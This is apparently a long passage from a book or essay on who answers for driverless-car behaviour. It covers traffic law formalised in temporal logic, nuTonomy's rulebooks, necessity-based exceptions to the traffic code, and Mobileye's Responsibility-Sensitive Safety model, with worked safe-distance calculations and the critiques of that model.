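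Many people connected with a driverless car meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a brief break in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both have to answer for it. Testers, regulators and executives may have to answer for it too, even if they contributed only a little. Nobody can call all of these people to account, and singling out a few seems arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone suitably placed can step forward and take responsibility, which gives the others permission to hold that person answerable without injustice.

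David Shoemaker rejects answerability without fault. He holds that people answer only for what reflects their own judgement, and the lorry driver's accident does not reflect his. This disagreement matters less for the taxi. If the man in the side road takes the gap and a motorcyclist hits him, the taxi's readiness to leave gaps reflects the company staff's judgement about how the car should weigh his time against the risk. Even on Shoemaker's view, they may have to answer for it. The company is the obvious one to speak for them, because it set the policy, can change it and has the records of what the car detected.

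However, Kiener's account applies only to harm. A taxi that closes every gap may never hurt anyone, in which case Carol and Dan have nothing to answer for. The man waiting in the side road has lost a minute, as he would have if a selfish driver had closed the gap. If a thousand taxis in his city do the same every evening, his complaint is about a policy, and he could take it to the company or to the city's elected officials.

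## Traffic law written in logic, and rules that conflict

A company that decides in advance how its taxis will behave around other people must express those decisions in a form that software can check. Traffic law looks like a good place to start, since legislators have already made many of the decisions. For about a decade, computer scientists have been rewriting parts of it in formal logic so that a program can check whether a car is obeying. Some rules translate well, but others depend on undefined words, and sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once.

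### Logic with a clock

Ordinary logic deals with statements that are true or false, such as "the light is red". Traffic rules also concern the order in which things happen and how long they take, and temporal logic adds the vocabulary for this. Suppose a computer records a drive as a series of snapshots, each noting whether the light is red and whether the car has stopped. "Always" means in this snapshot and every later one, and "eventually" means in this snapshot or at least one later one. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example of a rule that if the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the intersection.

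Linear temporal logic, the simplest kind, describes the order of events but not how long anything lasts. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so a rule can refer to the last three seconds.

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues observed in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017) that traffic rules rarely contain the detail an engineer would expect. They put German overtaking rules into temporal logic and verified the result with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) adopts Rizaldi's distinction between codification, which turns a legal sentence into a formula, and concretisation, which decides what each term in the formula means on a real road. For example, a formula about safe distance can be well formed before anyone has decided how many metres are safe.

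### Keeping a safe distance

Germany's rule on following distance is § 4(1) of its road traffic regulations. Drivers must, as a rule, stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The driver in front must not brake hard without a compelling reason. In 2020 Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, split this paragraph into one rule for following and another for braking. They wrote out each rule in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then turned it into a formula. With its symbols partly spelled out, the formula for following is:

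always (same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬ once in last 3 s (cut-in ∧ previously ¬ cut-in) ⇒ safe distance)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and A ⇒ B means "if A, then B". The rule is that at all times, if another vehicle is ahead in the same lane and did not start to cut in within the last three seconds, the following car must keep the safe distance. A vehicle counts as cutting in when it occupies more than one lane, including the follower's, and is heading towards the follower's side.

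Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h on a motorway when another car moves into its lane 8 metres ahead. Without the exception, the driver behind would be in breach as soon as the other car crossed the line, despite having done nothing. The exception allows three seconds to ease off and open the gap, so the driver is in breach only if the gap is still too short after that.

The phrase "cut-in ∧ previously ¬ cut-in" is true only in the snapshot where the cut-in begins. Without "previously ¬ cut-in", the three seconds would restart in every snapshot until the other car had finished moving across, so a driver who straddled two lanes for a minute would suspend the rule for that whole minute.

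The words "as a rule" in § 4(1) allow exceptions that the regulations do not list. The formula replaces those words with "always" and a single exception. If a court recognised another exception, somebody would have to add it to the "if" part of the formula, where *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* also puts exceptions.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that such precision suits driverless cars better than it suits people. In their view, traffic law is vague because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, whereas a driverless car records its surroundings. This explains only some of the vagueness. A recording can show that two cars were 8 metres apart, but somebody still has to decide whether that was enough.

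### Scoring human drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on more than 2,500 recordings of vehicles, each several seconds long, mostly from drone footage of German motorways. About 63% of the vehicles kept the safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed rules, and nearly 95% avoided unnecessary braking. Only 37% obeyed every rule the researchers checked. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, on U-turns and reversing, and on leaving a lane for emergency vehicles, but the recordings contained no situations that tested them.

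These results could mean that most people drive illegally or that the formulas are stricter than the law. For following distance, the second explanation is less likely, because many drivers were too close even under lenient settings. The researchers assumed that the following driver reacts in 0.3 seconds and can brake almost as hard as the vehicle ahead. At 108 km/h behind a car going equally fast, these assumptions give a safe distance of only about 11 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a person, the distance is about 32 metres, and fewer drivers would have passed.

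The formula also treats a car that is 10 centimetres too close the same as one that is 10 metres too close. Signal temporal logic, a related language, can express how far a car is from breaking a rule, or how badly it has broken it. The 2025 survey lists this among the advantages of temporal logic. Such a score is more useful than a pass or fail result to an engineer trying to improve the car's driving, and it would help a court tell a lapse from recklessness.

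### What counts as hindering someone

Germany's traffic regulations open with a duty that is much harder to translate into logic. § 1 requires constant care and mutual consideration from everyone in traffic. It forbids people to harm or endanger others, or to hinder or annoy them more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. The Federal Court of Justice resorted to the duty of consideration in the Hamburg case of the car and the lorry.

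Maierhofer and colleagues cite the second paragraph of § 1 as a source for two of their formulas. One of them forbids driving so slowly that the car impedes the traffic flow. To make this checkable, they set a threshold of 15 metres a second below the speed the car could be expected to drive at, which they took to be about 132 km/h on a motorway without a speed limit. So a car with no slow vehicle ahead of it breaks the rule there at anything below about 78 km/h, even if there is no traffic behind it to impede. The formula also has no term for a good reason to drive slowly, such as a damaged tyre, though § 3(2) of the regulations allows for one.

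Their other formula forbids a car in another lane from moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead on a slip road is about to join the motorway. A vehicle counts as "about to join" if it joins later in the recording. This works for judging a drive afterwards, but a car on the road has to predict whether the vehicle will join. The ban also has no time limit, so a car that moves right long after passing the slip road would still break the rule if the recording were long enough. This hardly matters with recordings of a few seconds, but it shows that a precise formula can forbid something its writers had no reason to forbid.

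These formulas cover only part of § 1. A car could obey both and still hinder someone by closing every gap in a queue or by stopping beside a family at the kerb. More formulas would cover more cases, but the duty exists partly to cover cases that other rules miss.

Different translators may also fill the gaps differently. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in later work on intersections, found that only two of the earlier projects they listed had drawn on court decisions and lawyers' comments. Two teams once independently translated the same two Nevada traffic rules, and the exercise showed that it was hard to derive a complete specification from the rules as written.

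Writing formulas by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. *TR2MTL* (2024) uses one to turn traffic rules into metric temporal logic. By October 2025, extracting formal rules directly from legal text was common enough for *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* to treat it as one of two main lines of work in the field. Language models can speed up codification, but concretisation requires numbers that aren't in the statute, such as the three seconds and the 15 metres a second. A model that supplied such numbers would be taking them from elsewhere, perhaps a court decision or an engineering paper, or making them up. Someone with legal authority would still have to approve them.

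### Prakken on exceptions and vague terms

In *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law* (2017), the legal scholar and computer scientist Henry Prakken examined the Dutch traffic rules and found them fairly precise by legal standards. People have to coordinate quickly on the road, which requires clear rules. Yet the Dutch rules also contain many vague terms. For example, drivers must keep to the right "as much as possible". Taken literally, this would mean scraping along the kerb, so Prakken reads it as keeping as far right as is reasonable in the traffic.

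His best example is Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to cause danger on the road or impede traffic. It covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and it makes an exception to the specific rules when following them would cause danger or obstruct traffic. Germany's § 1 can do the first of these in much the same way, as it did in Hamburg.

The unstated exception is a bigger problem for a translator than the missing prohibition, which can be added later without changing the existing formulas. The exception might apply to any of them, so writing it out would mean listing, for each rule, the situations in which obeying it is dangerous. Prakken describes a Google car that Californian police stopped for holding up a queue at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety. The police considered this a breach of the state's rule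 against impeding traffic, though that rule makes an exception where a low speed is "necessary for safe operation". Google and the police therefore disagreed about whether the low speed was necessary, and measuring the car's speed could not have settled that.

Other terms are clear to people but hard for machines to apply. Dutch road users must not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession, so an automated car has to recognise one. Recognition has improved a great deal since 2017, and this is probably the most dated part of Prakken's analysis. But he also gives an example that depends on local knowledge, in which a Dutch court remarked that it is not unusual for cyclists in a large city such as Amsterdam to ride in the dark without lights. Drivers there therefore have to allow for cyclists who break the law.

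Prakken concluded that a driverless car's behaviour should be rule-guided, not rule-governed. Legal rules would be one influence among several, and social conventions, people's goals and common sense could sometimes override them. For example, the car might slightly exceed the speed limit in a line of cars that are all doing the same, or pass a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nobody is coming. This describes human driving well, but it is hard to use as a specification because it does not define when the other factors should override the law.

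He was also less worried than many lawyers about systems that cannot explain their decisions. He reasoned that a car mostly meets ordinary situations and that its main task is to behave lawfully, not to justify its behaviour. That is reasonable if the aim is good driving, but less so when a court has to decide who was responsible for a crash.

### A van, a solid line and a cyclist

Traffic rules written as logical formulas that a car must always satisfy cause problems when two of them conflict. Suppose a van is parked across a car's lane and the centre line is solid. If the rules are "never cross a solid line" and "never hold up traffic", the car can't obey both, so a planner that accepts only lawful routes would find none.

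One solution is to list exceptions, and another is to rank the rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) reports that researchers who formalised Queensland's overtaking rules resolved conflicts by giving some rules priority. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed this idea in detail in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), written at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company then owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv.

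In a rulebook, each rule assigns a score to what happens. A score of zero means the car complied fully, and higher scores mean worse violations. Speeding could be scored by multiplying the seconds the car spends above the limit by how far it exceeds it. A rule against hurting people could be scored by the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies. The car therefore always has a best available option, even when every option breaks some rule.

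The rules are then put in a partial order, in which some rules rank above others but some pairs may stay unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranking one. Suppose the car can do three things about the van, with these scores:

| What the car does | Shortfall in the cyclist's space | Time over the solid line | Delay |
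|---|---|---|---|
| Waits until the van leaves | 0 m | 0 s | 300 s |
| Passes after the cyclist has gone by | 0 m | 5 s | 10 s |
| Passes at once | 0.9 m | 5 s | 0 s |

The shortfall assumes that a cyclist should have 1.5 metres of space and would get only 0.6 if the car went at once.

If the cyclist's space ranks first, the solid line second and delay third, the car waits five minutes for the van to leave. Waiting is as good for the cyclist as letting the cyclist go by and then crossing the line, and it also obeys the solid line rule, so the length of the delay doesn't affect the choice. If delay ranks second and the solid line third, the car lets the cyclist go by and then crosses the line. If delay ranks first, the car goes at once and squeezes past the cyclist.

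Suppose instead that somebody ranks the cyclist's space above the other two rules and leaves those two unranked. This rules out passing at once, because both alternatives are better for the cyclist. Neither alternative ranks above the other, so the manufacturer may choose between them. Censi and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, because a regulator could fix only the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to each manufacturer.

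They tested a similar choice with the planning software for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. The car had to get past a stationary vehicle. When staying in lane ranked above keeping clear of the vehicle, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed close by. When the ranking was reversed, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

In another, less comfortable experiment, they presented the software with two simulated vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one travelling the wrong way in the car's own lane and the other in the oncoming lane. A collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, because it would have more room to brake there and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by somebody else, an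 order that protected the company from blame, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed.

A strict ranking also has the drawback that, if the cyclist's space comes first, a shortfall of one centimetre outweighs any delay, however long. Rulebooks allow designers to put rules on the same level and add up their weighted scores, so that a long enough delay can outweigh a centimetre. Someone then has to decide how many seconds of delay equal a centimetre of space.

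### When a car may break the code

Other writers think much of the ranking is already in the law. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the duty of care that drivers owe each road user. Under its principles, a car may depart from the traffic code only to avoid an imminent collision that it cannot avoid lawfully, and only if following the code would do more harm and departing from it would not breach the car's duty of care to anyone else.

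They base this on the defence of necessity in American law. In Florida, for instance, defendants have to show that they faced a real and imminent danger of significant harm, that they did not intentionally cause it, that they had no reasonable lawful way to avoid it, and that the harm they avoided outweighed the harm they did. In *People v. Morris* (1987), which concerned reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The defence is a limited guide to programming, however, because a jury considers it after the event, once the defendant has admitted breaking the law, whereas a car has to judge in advance whether the danger is real and whether it has an alternative.

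D'Amato and colleagues illustrate their principles with a pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road. The car cannot stop in time, and a double yellow line separates it from the oncoming lane. The car may cross the line to avoid her if the oncoming lane is empty and the car can return to its own side. If swerving would bring the car too close to an oncoming vehicle, it has to stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit her, because it may not avoid her by endangering someone else.

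This avoids calculating whose life is worth more, but it has a harsh consequence. "Too close" means inside a safety margin around the car, which the authors call the duty of care envelope, and a vehicle could enter that margin without colliding. The car might therefore hit a pedestrian when it could have narrowly missed both her and the oncoming vehicle. The authors recognise that an overly cautious margin could rule out good evasive manoeuvres, and recommend against making it too large. But this leaves a lot to whoever sets its size, since the car might hit the pedestrian with a two-metre margin but swerve with a one-metre margin.

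Under their principles, however, the car may not break an explicit rule to get past the parked van, because waiting behind it puts nobody in imminent danger. But if the rule needs interpretation, the car may choose the reading that keeps traffic moving, as long as this creates no unreasonable risk. Where the law allows drivers to cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, D'Amato and colleagues would let a car count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction. Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code specifically allows drivers to cross a solid white line on their side to pass a stationary vehicle, if it is necessary and safe and the road is clear. The road is not clear while the cyclist is approaching, so the car should wait for her to pass before going.

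American courts have settled some of these questions too. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), Texas's highest criminal court said that leaving one's lane is not an offence when it is prudent to do so to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. Decisions like this help engineers, but they bind courts in only one state, and few driving disputes reach an appeal. D'Amato and colleagues nevertheless call the task "simply a matter of translating the principles into engineering requirements", though their own discussion of margins suggests that it involves more than translation.

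### Speeding, mounting the kerb and learning from examples

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, argue that cars should be able to break traffic rules whenever this makes the road safer overall. The stricter view is that a car may break explicit rules only to avoid an imminent collision. They discuss exceeding the speed limit and mounting the pavement, using responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales.

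Some respondents thought a driverless car should never speed. They argued that it should not start a manoeuvre that needs extra speed, and that any tolerance would soon become the real limit. Others would allow speeding for a few seconds, to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives or to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops. Most respondents would let a car mount the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A smaller majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third would allow it just to keep traffic moving.

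D'Amato and colleagues could accept the last-resort case, if nobody was on the pavement. Mounting the pavement to let an ambulance through is harder to justify, since no collision is imminent. British law excuses driving on a footpath to save a life or deal with a similar emergency, but the Law Commission found very little case law on what this covers. The Highway Code advises drivers to avoid mounting the kerb for emergency vehicles. A human driver can edge two wheels onto an empty pavement and expect the police to overlook it, but a driverless car records every breach. Reed and colleagues point out that these records make it harder to keep relying on discretion about which minor breaches to prosecute.

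They doubt that a car could learn when to break a rule from examples alone. No collection of recordings covers every situation, and collisions are rare. Recordings also show what drivers did but not the values behind it, so the car has no principle to apply to a new situation. Lastly, a car that learned this way could not justify its decision if it were challenged in court.

Simulated rare scenes such as Wayve's have since weakened the first objection, and written explanations such as Nvidia's partly answer the last. The objection about values has held up better, but Reed and colleagues overstate it. They say, based on research published in 2020, that a car cannot learn human values from people's behaviour or feedback. Language models can now apply written principles to scenes that nobody described in advance, as Li and colleagues tried to do with local drivers' handbooks, but somebody still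 has to choose the principles. A network trained on human driving would learn that people mount the kerb both to let ambulances through and to save themselves a short wait, but the recordings alone would not show that only the first is a good reason.

Reed and colleagues want governments to supply what they call ethical goal functions. These would define good and bad driving mathematically, and the car would choose the course with the highest value. Citizens would help develop the functions, and legislators would adopt and revise them. Manufacturers could still make one car feel sportier than another within the limits these functions set. Reed and colleagues do not provide such a function, so it is hard to say whether people who disagree about mounting the kerb would agree on one.

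### Who sets the order

Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Their production software had about 15. They thought human safety clearly belonged at the top and nearly every other priority was open to discussion. They believed engineers should not settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, which called for national or global regulation after an informed public debate. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* differs in emphasis, describing the foundational rules as "defined by our team" and offering the structure as a guide for public officials.

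In either case, ranking moves judgement from the driver to the people who set the order. They have time to think and can consult cyclists as well as carmakers, while a driver behind a van has a few seconds and may be late for work. They can also publish the result, and every car will then treat the same scene in the same way. But like Aristotle's lawmaker, they cannot see the particular van that the driver is behind.

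The order is also only one of their decisions. In the example above, somebody chose 1.5 metres as the right amount of space for a cyclist. If they had chosen 0.6 metres, passing at once would not have violated the rule about her space, and the car would have squeezed past her under either order that puts delay above the solid line. Censi and colleagues suggest that cars could learn a minimum clearance from data, to fit the local driving culture. If drivers in a city habitually pass cyclists too closely, a car that learned its clearance there could do the same, even with a ranking that puts cyclists first.

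Some judgement also has to happen on the road. The delay of 300 seconds is a prediction, and it would be wrong if the van's driver had just climbed back into her seat. A human driver who saw her would wait a moment without changing any priorities. The car would do the same only if its software detected her and revised the estimate.

Adding rules for new situations is also difficult. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car, and the rulebook has no rule about ambulances. Censi and colleagues explain that, in general, a new rule is sure to preserve the existing preferences only if it ranks last. But an ambulance rule ranked last would matter only when the car's options tied on every other rule, so it wouldn't help here, where the solid line would still take priority. If the rule ranked near the top, it could change what the car does in other scenes where its developers had already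 tested and approved its behaviour. They would have to check those scenes again, and somebody would have to decide whether the ambulance ranks above the cyclist.

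## Mobileye's formula for safe distance and fault

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, tried to use five rules where a full rulebook might need about 200. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents the model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS, which does not replace the traffic code, defines when a car has been driven carefully enough that a collision would not be its fault.

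Mobileye's researchers started from the legal duty of care, whose meaning depends on changing social norms and past court decisions. Nobody can program a car to take "reasonable care" without first deciding what that is, so they proposed one interpretation in mathematical form. It had to agree with how people understand the duty, let the car drive usefully, and be simple enough to verify. The need to drive usefully ruled out some very cautious interpretations. For example, a car that changed lanes only when nobody else had to adjust would block traffic in most places.

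The Mobileye researchers also wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles. Americans have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. The researchers thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer, which would take about 30 billion miles to demonstrate. A company would have to start the count again whenever it changed its planning software.

### Five rules of common sense

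The model formalises five rules:

1. Never run into the back of another vehicle.
2. Do not move in front of or beside others so closely that it endangers them.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless that would cause a different one.

Under the third rule, a driver with a green light has priority but still has to avoid hitting anyone if she can. If a car is stuck in the junction after its light has turned red, a driver approaching on green has to brake for it, provided there is room to stop. Under the fourth rule, a driver coming out from behind a building has to allow for cars she cannot see, but may assume they are not going faster than some reasonable limit, because otherwise she could never pull out.

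Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS* (2023) presents these as informal rules that experienced drivers follow by intuition. The German regulations and Britain's Highway Code already contain versions of several, but mostly without the numbers that RSS requires.

### How far behind is far enough

The first rule requires a minimum distance between a car and the one in front. The worst case the model considers is that the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect, while the rear car is still accelerating and takes a moment to respond. The minimum distance is then:

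d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f: the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ (rho): the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min: the gentlest braking the rear car may use once it responds
- b_max: the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car

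The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. By then its speed has risen to v_r + a·ρ. A car braking at a constant rate stops in a distance equal to its speed squared divided by twice that rate, which gives the third term. The formula subtracts the last term, the front car's stopping distance, because the front car also moves forward while it brakes.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 metres in its response time, plus about 0.4 metres from accelerating, and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The minimum gap is therefore 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. Each of the other rows below changes one number.

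| Assumption | Minimum gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 43 m | 2.2 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m | 1.2 |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m | 3.1 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 68 m | 3.4 |

The formula is exact, but it does not determine any of these assumptions. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but not how hard a driver may reasonably expect the car in front to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged this and wanted regulators to choose the values, which could differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry and icy roads. A very high b_max would cover more emergencies, but it would make the car treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

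Mobileye describes the first rule as a mathematical version of the two-second rule taught in driving lessons. At 20 m/s, a car travels 40 metres in two seconds, which is close to the distance in the first row of the table. But the formula also allows 24 metres if the car commits to braking harder.

### What the proof guarantees

The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, but the distance it gives also prevents a collision before they stop. The proof assumes that the front car's hardest braking is stronger than the rear car's gentlest. Once the front car is the slower of the two, it stays slower until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

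When the gap falls below the minimum, the situation is dangerous under the model, which requires a "proper response". During its response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a, and it must then brake at b_min or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. The situation must become dangerous before two cars can collide, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the proper response to prevent a collision. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to each later dangerous situation on the journey.

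The car can make this calculation separately for each vehicle around it and obey the strictest result. This works only because the definitions never require conflicting actions. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The researchers defined similar distances and responses for sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users. They concluded that there would be no collisions if everyone obeyed these rules, a result they called "utopia". The proof guarantees less for one car among ordinary drivers, since a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot stop the cars on either side from converging on it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, compares the model's rules to contracts, in which each road user must keep certain promises and may rely on the others to keep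 theirs. He adds that some assumptions are unrelated to other drivers' conduct, such as that no comet will hit the car in front.

More ordinary events can also violate the assumptions. The front car may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than brakes could stop it, or the rear car may have worn brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated the minimum safe gap for two cars travelling at 25 m/s in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by Intel, which then owned Mobileye. The gap was about 40 metres if the rear car could brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, but as much as 727 metres if the rear car was on ice and the front car was on a good surface.

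Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes, a case the original proof excludes. Suppose a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², and the other numbers are as before. The car would stop in less distance than the lorry, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the car would close in by about 2.4 metres before its better brakes took effect, so it would hit the lorry if it started with no gap. They added a calculation to cover such cases.

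The proof also assumes that the car knows what is around it. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a car cannot be sure of obeying the first rule if its sensors miss the vehicle ahead. Mobileye treats this as a separate problem and tries to reduce such errors by using two perception systems, one based on cameras and the other on radar and lidar. This may make missed vehicles rare, but only statistical evidence can show that it does.

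### Working backwards from a collision

The same definitions also determine who is at fault. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so an investigator looks for the moment when they became too close in both directions. If one car was following another in the same lane, they were already too close sideways, so the lengthwise distance became unsafe last and the rear driver had to brake. If the cars were side by side, the sideways distance became unsafe last, and whoever was drifting towards the other had to stop drifting. Any driver who didn't respond as required is at fault.

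Mobileye's formula improves on the simple rule that the driver behind is always to blame. Under it, a driver is responsible if she swerves into a short gap and the car behind then hits her, or if she rolls backwards down a hill into the car behind.

In some collisions nobody is clearly responsible. Suppose a car is following a van at a safe distance, and the van swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle that it had been hiding. The car cannot stop in time and hits the stationary vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not blame the car, because it was entitled to assume that the van was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The van's driver broke the rules but was not part of the collision, and an insurer would still have to decide who pays.

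More than one driver can also be responsible under the model, but it cannot divide the blame between them as the English court did in *Powell v Moody*. It doesn't settle who goes first when neither lane has priority, as in the Hamburg case. Both vehicles there would have had to brake, which would have prevented the collision but left the drivers to work out the order themselves.

Hasuo explains that manufacturers find the model attractive because they do not know how much liability they are taking on, and under RSS a car that follows the rules is not responsible for an accident. However, a company with an interest in limiting its liability proposed this definition of responsibility, and courts do not have to accept it. Records showing that the car kept the required distance could be good evidence of reasonable care, but a judge could still find that the manufacturer had chosen the wrong values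 for the formula.

### A standard for assumptions

In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions in safety models for automated driving (IEEE, 2022). For a set of driving scenarios, it lists a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider. For instance, a developer modelling how one car follows another has to assume something about how hard the car in front might brake. The standard does not prescribe Mobileye's formula, although Hasuo reports that supporters of RSS had often promoted it in such standardisation work.

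IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and that complying with it does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. A companion document, IEEE 3321 (2024), covers how to find values or ranges for the assumptions, depending on the performance a developer is aiming for. Two companies could follow both documents and still choose different safe distances. The standard makes it easier to notice when a developer has left out an assumption, but somebody still has to judge whether the chosen values are reasonable. IEEE approved an amendment, 2846a, in 2025, with the same limits on its scope.

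### When other drivers fill the gap

A gap of 43 metres has room for several cars, and on a busy road other drivers will use it. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 m/s and another car, at the same speed, cuts in 20 metres ahead. The other car has broken the second rule, but the driverless car must still get back to a safe distance. If it responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it has to slow to about 16 m/s before the gap is large enough. The drivers behind have to slow down too, and another driver may move into the new gap.

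One reply is that the car need not brake so sharply, because when another driver has caused the danger, the model allows any manoeuvre that avoids a collision and restores a safe distance within a planned time. The German motorway formula similarly allows three seconds after a cut-in. Another reply is to raise b_min to 6 m/s², which reduces the required gap to 24 metres but commits the car to braking harder in an emergency. Harder braking is worse for the car's passengers and leaves the driver behind less time to react.

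Koopman and colleagues proposed to vary the numbers with the conditions. They would divide driving into many small sets of conditions, such as a flat dry road or an icy hill, and prove safety separately for each. The car would keep a long gap only where it might need one. It could also use clues about what is likely to happen. It should slow right down when a ball rolls into the street, but traffic would stop if it assumed that every parked car hid a child about to run out. This describes well what experienced drivers do. However, the car can still choose the wrong set of conditions, and the proof does not cover that mistake.

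Hasuo suggests giving the car more ways to respond. If it may swerve as well as brake, it can safely follow more closely, at least when there is room beside it.

### Different numbers in different places

Mobileye presents the formula's adjustable parameters as an advantage, since one country might want longer gaps between cars and another smoother traffic, just as countries set different speed limits. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) says the parameters set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

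This makes fault depend partly on where a collision happens. A car following at 30 metres in the example above would be too close in a country that set b_min at 4 m/s², but not in one that set it at 6. Speed limits have the same effect, and few people object to that. Basing the numbers on local driving habits would be more worrying. Many drivers in the German motorway recordings followed too closely, and a regulator who treated their following distances as the norm would be approving tailgating.

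Many local customs also do not concern distance. In Pittsburgh, a driver waiting to turn left expects to go before oncoming cars, and no value of b_max can represent that expectation. The third rule would make an oncoming car brake for that driver if it could, which would prevent a crash, but the rule does not describe the custom.

### Blameless but not good

A car can satisfy the model and still drive badly. At a junction, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car without priority pull out as long as the one on the main road can stop in time, because otherwise it might never get out in dense traffic. With the numbers used above, a car could pull out from a standstill 70 metres ahead of one travelling at 20 m/s. The second driver would have to brake sharply for a car that should have given way, but the distance would still be safe under the formula. The model also never requires a car to let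 someone in, since closing a gap in a queue endangers nobody.

In a more serious example, a pedestrian stands at a crossing on red while a car approaches on green. If she steps out when the car has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out later and the car hits her, it is not responsible under the formula. The researchers conclude that the car can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". But a good driver who saw that she was a small child, or was looking at her phone, would slow down before she moved. Mobileye's own 2023 article praises this kind of caution. It opens with a driver who has right of way but keeps a foot over the brake, and avoids both a car that fails to yield and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van.

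Mobileye could answer that RSS only sets the limits and that other software chooses how to drive within them. According to the 2017 paper, the safety constraints are for extreme cases, and a comfortable ride should rarely need them. This is a fair reply if the aim is to prevent collisions. But most of what makes someone a considerate driver then has to come from the other software, which the proof does not cover.

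The fifth rule requires a driverless car to prevent some collisions that another driver would cause. Suppose a car in the right-hand lane drifts towards a driverless car in the middle. If the other driver does not correct the drift, and braking or moving left would prevent a collision, the driverless car must do so even though it has done nothing wrong. If it fails to, it shares the responsibility. It may brake as hard as b_max, because any car behind it should have left room for that, but it may not move left if doing so would break its obligations to a car in the left-hand lane.

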